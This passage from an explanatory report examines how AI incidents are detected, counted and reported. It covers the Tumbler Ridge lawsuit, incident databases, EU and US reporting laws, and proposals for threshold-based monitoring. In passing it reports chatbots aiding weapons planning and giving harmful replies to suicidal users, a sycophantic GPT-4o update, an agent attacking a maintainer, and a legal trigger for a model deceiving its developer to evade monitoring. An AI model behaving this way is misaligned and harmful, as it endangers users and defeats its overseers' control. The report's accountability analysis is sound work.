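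The province's eight claims include negligence, a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". The last will be difficult to prove. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case about terrorist content on social networks, the US Supreme Court required conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and found that running a platform that terrorists also used did not meet that standard. The plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI's staff had read this user's messages. But the staff read them on the user's first account, which they then closed, and much of the reported help with weapons came through another account that the company says it did not know about.

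The complaint about ChatGPT's replies would remain even if OpenAI had reported everything it saw to the police. The chatbot's replies are also the main issue in the April 2025 attack at Florida State University. Mother Jones analysed a year of chat logs from the man charged with that attack and criticised the chatbot's behaviour. Safer replies would not depend on anyone noticing the user, while a different threshold for referring users to the police would help in such a case only if a filter had first brought the conversations to a reviewer.

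Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation in February if OpenAI did not change quickly. Eby wanted a single national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities. This would take the decision away from company executives, but legislators would still have to decide how many reports of harmless people to accept. Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code so that prosecutors could hold AI companies responsible for crimes arising from their products. Her party has since lost power, and in November she called on the incoming premier, Lorne Doerkson, to confirm that his government would continue the lawsuit and keep pressing for the amendments, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026).

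## Who detects the failures and when they must be reported

When OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025, no law specific to AI required the company to tell anyone. Most of what the public knows about such failures comes from journalists, lawsuits and researchers, and volunteers collect much of it. Laws that require companies to report failures are new, and most apply only after very serious harm.

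### How two databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, depends on people who send in links, mostly to news articles. Editors check whether an AI system played a part in some harm or near miss, then file all the articles about one event under a single number. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, an average of about 40 each. Most of those who described their methods submitted stories they came across, so the database will probably never include a failure that no contributor reads about.

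The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is automated. It takes its news from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then classify each group as an incident, a hazard or unrelated news.

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Editors keep adding events to past years, so both totals may still rise. The database has since grown faster, adding 466 entries (numbers 1153 to 1618) from August 2025 to July 2026, according to roundups by Atherton, one of its editors, though many of those entries cover older events.

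AIM's numbers are much larger. Its monthly count of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, and by September 2026 it held about 17,000 incidents and hazards. The hazard category is broad, and each hazard adds one to the total, whether it is a prevented attack or a public warning. Recent examples on the monitor's public page, OECD's *AIM* (2025), included a warning about job cuts from the head of the Australian bank ANZ, a disagreement between an investor and a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum over whether AI would crash Bitcoin, and a police raid in Argentina, after an FBI alert, on the home of a teenager who had allegedly used ChatGPT to plan a school attack.

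### Why counts do not measure frequency

For either database to count a case, someone has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved, record it and pass the record on. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition. If half of all cases passed each of these six steps, only one in 64 would be counted. Dramatic events reported in English are the most likely to be counted, and the share of cases counted changes over time. In Booth (2026), *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Atherton attributes part of the rise to greater media scrutiny and calls published reports "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed.

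Editors' interests also affect which incidents are recorded. At least 15 of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that he had noticed reports of fake election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

The number of AIM entries can also differ greatly from the number of cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. Duplicates arise partly because AIM processes news in four-day windows, so a lawsuit filed months after a death can create a second entry.

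The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025, and a single entry can cover one death or thousands of conversations. Six described individuals, three described safety tests, and three summarised wider problems, including OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

#### Harm per use

Even a perfect count would leave out exposure, the number of opportunities for harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimated it for US conversations in which people sought support over suicide or self-harm, and arrived at 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Chatbots gave harmful or inadequate answers in about 2.4 million of them in the first year and 4 million in the second:

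2024: 2.4 million ÷ 4 million = 60%

2025: 4 million ÷ 12 million ≈ 33%

The number of bad answers rose by about two-thirds, but their share fell by almost half. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot. OpenAI also measured its error rates on deliberately difficult conversations, so the true shares were probably lower. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in their inputs, they estimated a 59% probability that exposure had grown while harm per conversation fell. This is weak support for saying that chatbots became safer, but a count of news stories could not have provided any.

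Other evidence also suggests caution about the rising totals. The OECD's page notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a separate method for the cases that AIM featured before November 2024, so comparisons across that date may partly reflect the change in method. The OECD's own analysis, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, treats the data as a record of media coverage.

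Surveys of companies do not depend on news coverage. In one that Stanford HAI reports and carried out with the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while the count in the AI Incident Database rose by 55%. Among the affected organisations, however, the share with three to five incidents grew from 30% to 50%. Surveys still miss incidents that the companies themselves did not notice.

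The databases are still useful for showing that a kind of failure has happened, preserving details that companies might not want on record, and giving a minimum number of cases. They are a poor guide to how much harm changes from year to year.

### How often companies find the failure first

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) used the AI Incident Database to study who detects failures. Of 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, organisations' own monitoring detected 24, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases revealed the other 456. In 77.1% of incidents, about 370, the study found no evidence of the continuing monitoring that the EU's AI Act describes.

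These numbers are consistent with many of the cases in which a reader, a victim or a local police force noticed a mistake first. But they are weaker evidence about companies' monitoring than they appear.

The sample leaves out most failures that companies catch early, a bias that Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge. If an engineer notices that a chatbot is giving dangerous advice and restores the old version within an hour, there may be no news story or database entry. If companies had privately found and fixed 1,000 more failures, their own monitoring would have detected 1,024 of 1,480, or 69%. Nobody knows the real number, and the 5% describes only failures that became public.

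They also excluded malicious misuse, pure misinformation, scams and impersonation when they cut 1,365 records to 480. Their results therefore may not apply to cases like the Grok images, in which users deliberately asked for something harmful.

#### What a keyword search can find

The researchers used software to search news reports and database fields for words that suggested monitoring, reporting or corrective action. They did not ask companies about their monitoring or inspect any records. A journalist who writes about a wrongful arrest has little reason to describe the vendor's monitoring, so an article that doesn't mention it is weak evidence that there was none.

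Only 0.4% of incidents contained evidence of a data protection impact assessment, but companies seldom publish these documents, which they write before risky uses of personal data. For example, Canada's privacy commissioner examined a privacy assessment that xAI had written for its image model, but news stories from January 2026 about undressed women are unlikely to have mentioned it.

The study measures how often the public record contained signs of the monitoring that the AI Act would later require from some companies. "Non-compliant" does not mean that a company broke the law, because the Act's monitoring duty covers only high-risk systems and did not apply when these incidents happened.

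#### A partly circular comparison

Of the 24 incidents detected internally, 21 (87.5%) met the monitoring standard at least partly, compared with 24 of the other 456 (5.3%). The researchers call internal monitoring a strong indicator of better compliance and say it plausibly contributes directly to it.

However, the score for monitoring depended partly on how the incident came to light, because finding a failure through its own monitoring counted as evidence that an organisation had monitoring. A statistical test showed that chance was very unlikely to explain the gap in scores between organisations that found their own failures and those that did not, but no such test can remove the overlap between the two measures.

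A better study would have raters who did not know how the failure was discovered score the monitoring from documents written before the failure. It could then compare outcomes that matter to victims, such as how many days passed before the harm stopped.

In 57.5% of incidents, the researchers found signs that someone had recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure. Many organisations could evidently switch a system off but, at least on the public record, lacked a way to learn that they should.

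### What the law requires

#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act defines a serious incident as a failure that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

- Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on how it performs after release. High-risk uses include hiring, credit and some kinds of policing. A general chatbot, an image generator or a social feed does not normally count.
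- Article 73 requires the provider of such a system to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. The limit is 2 days for a serious disruption of infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days in other cases, as Sidhu and colleagues set out.
- Article 55 covers a different group, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk. They must report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The article itself gives no number of days.

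Duties for general-purpose models took effect in 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*. But legislators have postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). So of the three articles, only Article 55 is likely to matter to a company like OpenAI or xAI for now.

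A voluntary code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their obligations. It focuses on four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Measure 3.5 commits signatories to monitoring after release. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the code nor Article 72 specifies how to analyse the data, so two companies could both comply and publish figures that can't be compared.

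The EU also has no duty to combine or publish the reports it receives. A national authority could learn of a fault in one product while the AI Office learned of the same fault in the underlying model, and the public might not hear about either.

#### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies only to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

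Four kinds of event qualify, as Sidhu and colleagues set out:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

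The threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Deception is the only trigger that does not require harm to have occurred. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses the same definition of a critical safety incident. Neither state requires companies to tell the public. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction with mandatory reporting specific to AI.

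#### The Digital Services Act

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks at least once a year, and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, damage to elections and public security, gender-based violence, and serious harm to children or to people's physical and mental wellbeing.

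The assessment has to consider how the platform's recommender system and moderation affect these risks. Article 35 requires reasonable measures to reduce them, which may mean changing the recommender system. Independent auditors check compliance every year, and the platform sends its assessment to the European Commission and publishes it later.

This law is a better fit than the AI Act for a feed that slightly worsens many teenagers' health, because nobody has to identify a single event. Its weakness is that the platform writes the first assessment of its own risks. X's annual reports, for example, did not mention Grok as a risk.

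### Four cases under these rules

The table applies the EU rules now in force to four kinds of case, as if each had happened in the EU. Most of the real events happened elsewhere, and some came before the duties began.

| Case | Who would report what, and to whom | When | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok images | xAI: a serious incident involving fundamental rights, to the AI Office. X: an assessment of systemic risk, to the Commission | xAI: without undue delay. X: assessment before launching the feature, and yearly | xAI's duty depends on whether the image model counts as a systemic risk |
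| Suicide after chatbot conversations | The model's developer: a death, to the AI Office | Without undue delay | The developer may deny that the chatbot contributed |
| Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI: nothing under the AI Act for the flagged account. After the attack, the deaths, to the AI Office, if ChatGPT indirectly led to them | After the deaths, without undue delay | A flag is not a serious incident |
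| False alert about a school shooting | Nobody | No deadline | A brief scare is unlikely to count as serious harm, and the app is probably not high-risk |

California would probably not require a report in any of the four cases. A single suicide is far below its threshold for catastrophe, and so is the attack in Tumbler Ridge, which killed eight victims and injured about 25 people.

The entry for the suicide depends heavily on who judges causation. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, and a company in that position may worry that a report to a regulator will reach the family's lawyers. Legislators could reduce that worry by requiring a report whenever a death follows flagged conversations, and by stating that filing it is not an admission about the cause.

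The EU rule most relevant to Tumbler Ridge is Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, which is not specific to AI. It requires a hosting service to inform the police promptly if it suspects that a crime threatening someone's life has happened or is likely. Unlike OpenAI's policy in 2025, the article does not require the threat to be imminent. It covers services that store information at a user's request, and it is debatable whether that includes private conversations with a chatbot.

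A duty to report also fails when nobody can tell whose system caused the harm. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents in the AI Incident Database since 2023 involved an unknown developer. People who see a fake video on Facebook can identify Meta as the host, but the video may carry no trace of the tool that made it.

### A test of the escalation rules

The four cases suggest that a rule can look sensible and still miss obvious harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined this more systematically in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They built eight criteria from rules in health, finance, nuclear safety and other fields, then applied them to ten incidents to see which would qualify for escalation.

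The criteria work as a series of gates:

1. Was AI a causal factor?
2. Is the field excluded, as military uses often are?
3. Does the event require immediate action regardless of harm, such as help with a biological weapon?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that assessors should judge them together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require cooperation between countries?
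7. Is there permanent damage with effects across borders?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a fault elsewhere?

The framework sorts incidents into three groups. "Escalate" means that an incident needs international coordination, "alert" means that countries should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. Five of the ten incidents fell under "escalate", including the Grok images and psychological harm from chatbots. Two fell under "alert", including one in which an agent attacked a software maintainer, and the other three fell under "discard".

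#### The discarded warning

One of the discarded cases is listed as "failed escalation of credible risk signal". The appendix does not name the town, but it describes OpenAI's systems flagging violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and an alleged failure to alert the authorities. This description matches the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The other obvious candidate, the attack at Florida State University, has a different number in the AI Incident Database.

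The case failed at the first gate because Gomez and colleagues reasoned that the AI system was a possible way of detecting the danger and had no part in causing the deaths. They could still have considered the case important, since a local failure to call the police may not need a response from other governments.

Even so, the result shows that a rule that applies only when AI caused the harm does not cover a company that received a warning and did not pass it on. A hospital would investigate a nurse who failed to report a dangerous test result, even though the test did not make the patient ill.

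According to Mother Jones, ChatGPT often answered the shooter's questions about acquiring and modifying weapons. If the chat logs confirm this, the answer at the first gate may also change, because the system may have contributed to the attack as well as detected an early sign of it. The two failures would then need separate investigations.

#### Four patterns that hide harm

From the ten incidents and the texts of current laws, Gomez and colleagues identify four ways in which reporting rules miss harm.

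Some rules require a report only after confirmed harm, even when the danger is already clear. Under SB 53, a developer that discovers the theft of its model's weights does not have to report it until someone dies or is injured. By then the thief may have made copies, and the developer may never learn of the injury because the stolen model is running on someone else's computers. By contrast, countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

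Under many rules, assessors judge each event separately. They might rate one sexualised image as moderately harmful and never consider the combined effect of a million. By contrast, DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, requires firms to add together incidents that have the same cause. Under a similar rule for image generators, the Grok case would have counted as one large incident within hours.

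Other thresholds are hard to apply because a developer cannot easily tell from its logs when it has breached a law on fundamental rights, or when harm to someone's health has become "serious". California's numbers are clear but so high that a breach affecting 10,000 people, with documented psychological harm, could fall below them. DORA again falls between the two, with several measurable tests, including more than 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

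Reporting rules written for events do not fit ongoing conditions, which have no start or end date. If chatbots cause harm every day in every country, a rule that requires a report when harm spreads across borders always applies. Regulators would receive either constant alerts, which they would soon ignore, or none.

#### How far to trust the test

The four patterns are convincing mainly because readers can check them against the laws. The ten results are weaker evidence because the researchers chose the incidents and applied their own criteria, and they admit that other assessors might reach different answers.

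The two results closest to automated media are also inconsistent with the severity threshold. An incident needs a severity of at least 4 out of 5 to pass the fifth gate. Gomez and colleagues report that neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached 4 in any single category on their numerical scale, yet they classify both as "escalate" because the harm was severe when taken together. That judgment is reasonable, but it came from the assessors rather than the scale, so a company that wanted to avoid reporting could apply the same scale and leave the severity at 3.

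The study is more useful on incentives. Developers are usually the only ones who can see a hazard early. Doctors, families and police may see the injury but not the conversation that came before it. Voluntary reporting therefore leaves the decision to developers, who have the least reason to report because they have the most to lose.

Aviation has partly solved this problem by requiring investigations of near misses and conducting them without assigning blame. No binding AI rule requires companies to report near misses, according to Gomez and colleagues. Anthropic took 81 days to tell Philadelphia police about a false murder tip from its model. A shared register of such events might have warned other developers running similar tests.

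### Monitoring harm that has no start date

Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring for standing conditions. A regulator or company establishes the normal level of a harm, decides how far it may rise, and acts when it exceeds that limit. Banks already do this with fraud, expecting some losses every week and investigating when losses exceed the tolerance.

Suppose a chatbot company finds that, in an average week, 70 of every 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. The regulator sets a trigger 10% higher, at 77. The company doesn't have to do anything if the rate rises to 73, but if it reaches 79, the company must notify the regulator within three days, check its recent changes, and roll back an update if that appears to be the cause.

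In a service with 800 million weekly users, the difference between 70 and 77 represents 56,000 people. No single conversation would have revealed the increase, and no user would have known about it.

#### Choosing the sample

The trigger works only if the company examines enough conversations. If it samples 100,000 users a week, it will find 70 cases on average, but chance alone will produce 77 or more in about one week out of five. Staff would soon stop taking the alarm seriously. If it samples a million users a week, it will find 700 cases on average, and chance alone will produce 770 or more only about once every four years.

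A weekly figure could also be too slow. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o was live for four to five days, so the figure might have arrived after the rollback. A daily figure would be faster, but each day's sample would have to be as large as the weekly one to avoid false alarms.

#### An unacceptable normal

The method detects change, so the level of harm when monitoring begins becomes its baseline. If the rate stayed at 70 per 100,000, the service in the example would have 560,000 users a week with signs of psychosis or mania, and the alarm would never go off. Some of those people would have been ill without the chatbot, but if it made a tenth of them worse, it would be harming 56,000 people in a week that counts as normal.

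A regulator can reduce this problem by adding a limit on the chatbot's behaviour. For example, it could require that no more than 1% of replies to users with such signs support a delusion, and lower the limit each year. This would measure the chatbot's replies, which the company controls more directly than the number of users who are unwell.

The baseline can also drift. If the company recalculates it every quarter and the rate rises by 3% each time, no quarter will exceed the 10% tolerance. After two years the rate will have gone from 70 to almost 89 without an alert. Measured against the original baseline, the increase would have triggered an alert in the fourth quarter.

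An average can hide harm to a smaller group as well. If teenagers make up a tenth of users and their rate jumps from 70 to 130 while everyone else's stays at 70, the overall rate rises only to 76, just below the trigger. Companies that already estimate users' ages could calculate a separate rate for teenagers and give it a tighter limit.

#### Who chooses the measure

The company also decides what counts as a sign of psychosis. If it makes its classifier slightly stricter, the reported rate could fall from 80 to 72 even if the conversations stay the same. Outsiders could not tell whether the change was an honest attempt to reduce false positives.

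Companies do not yet use common definitions. OpenAI publishes estimates of users with signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal intent, while Anthropic has studied conversations that could reduce people's control over their own beliefs and decisions. Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations and found severe potential for this loss of control in fewer than one in 1,000. That share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Neither company's figures can serve as a baseline for the other's. Even experts can confuse the categories. Gomez and colleagues describe OpenAI's 0.07% estimate as including suicidal thoughts, for which the company gave a separate figure of 0.15%.

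They therefore want agreed categories of harm first, then continuous measurement, then limits. That order makes sense for comparing companies, but it could delay protection for years. A regulator could start sooner by comparing each company only with its own past. Whenever a company changed its classifier, an independent auditor would run both versions on the same stored sample of conversations, with names removed. If the old version found 80 cases per 100,000 and the new one found 72, the auditor would lower the trigger by the same proportion, from 77 to about 69, and the alarm would still go off.
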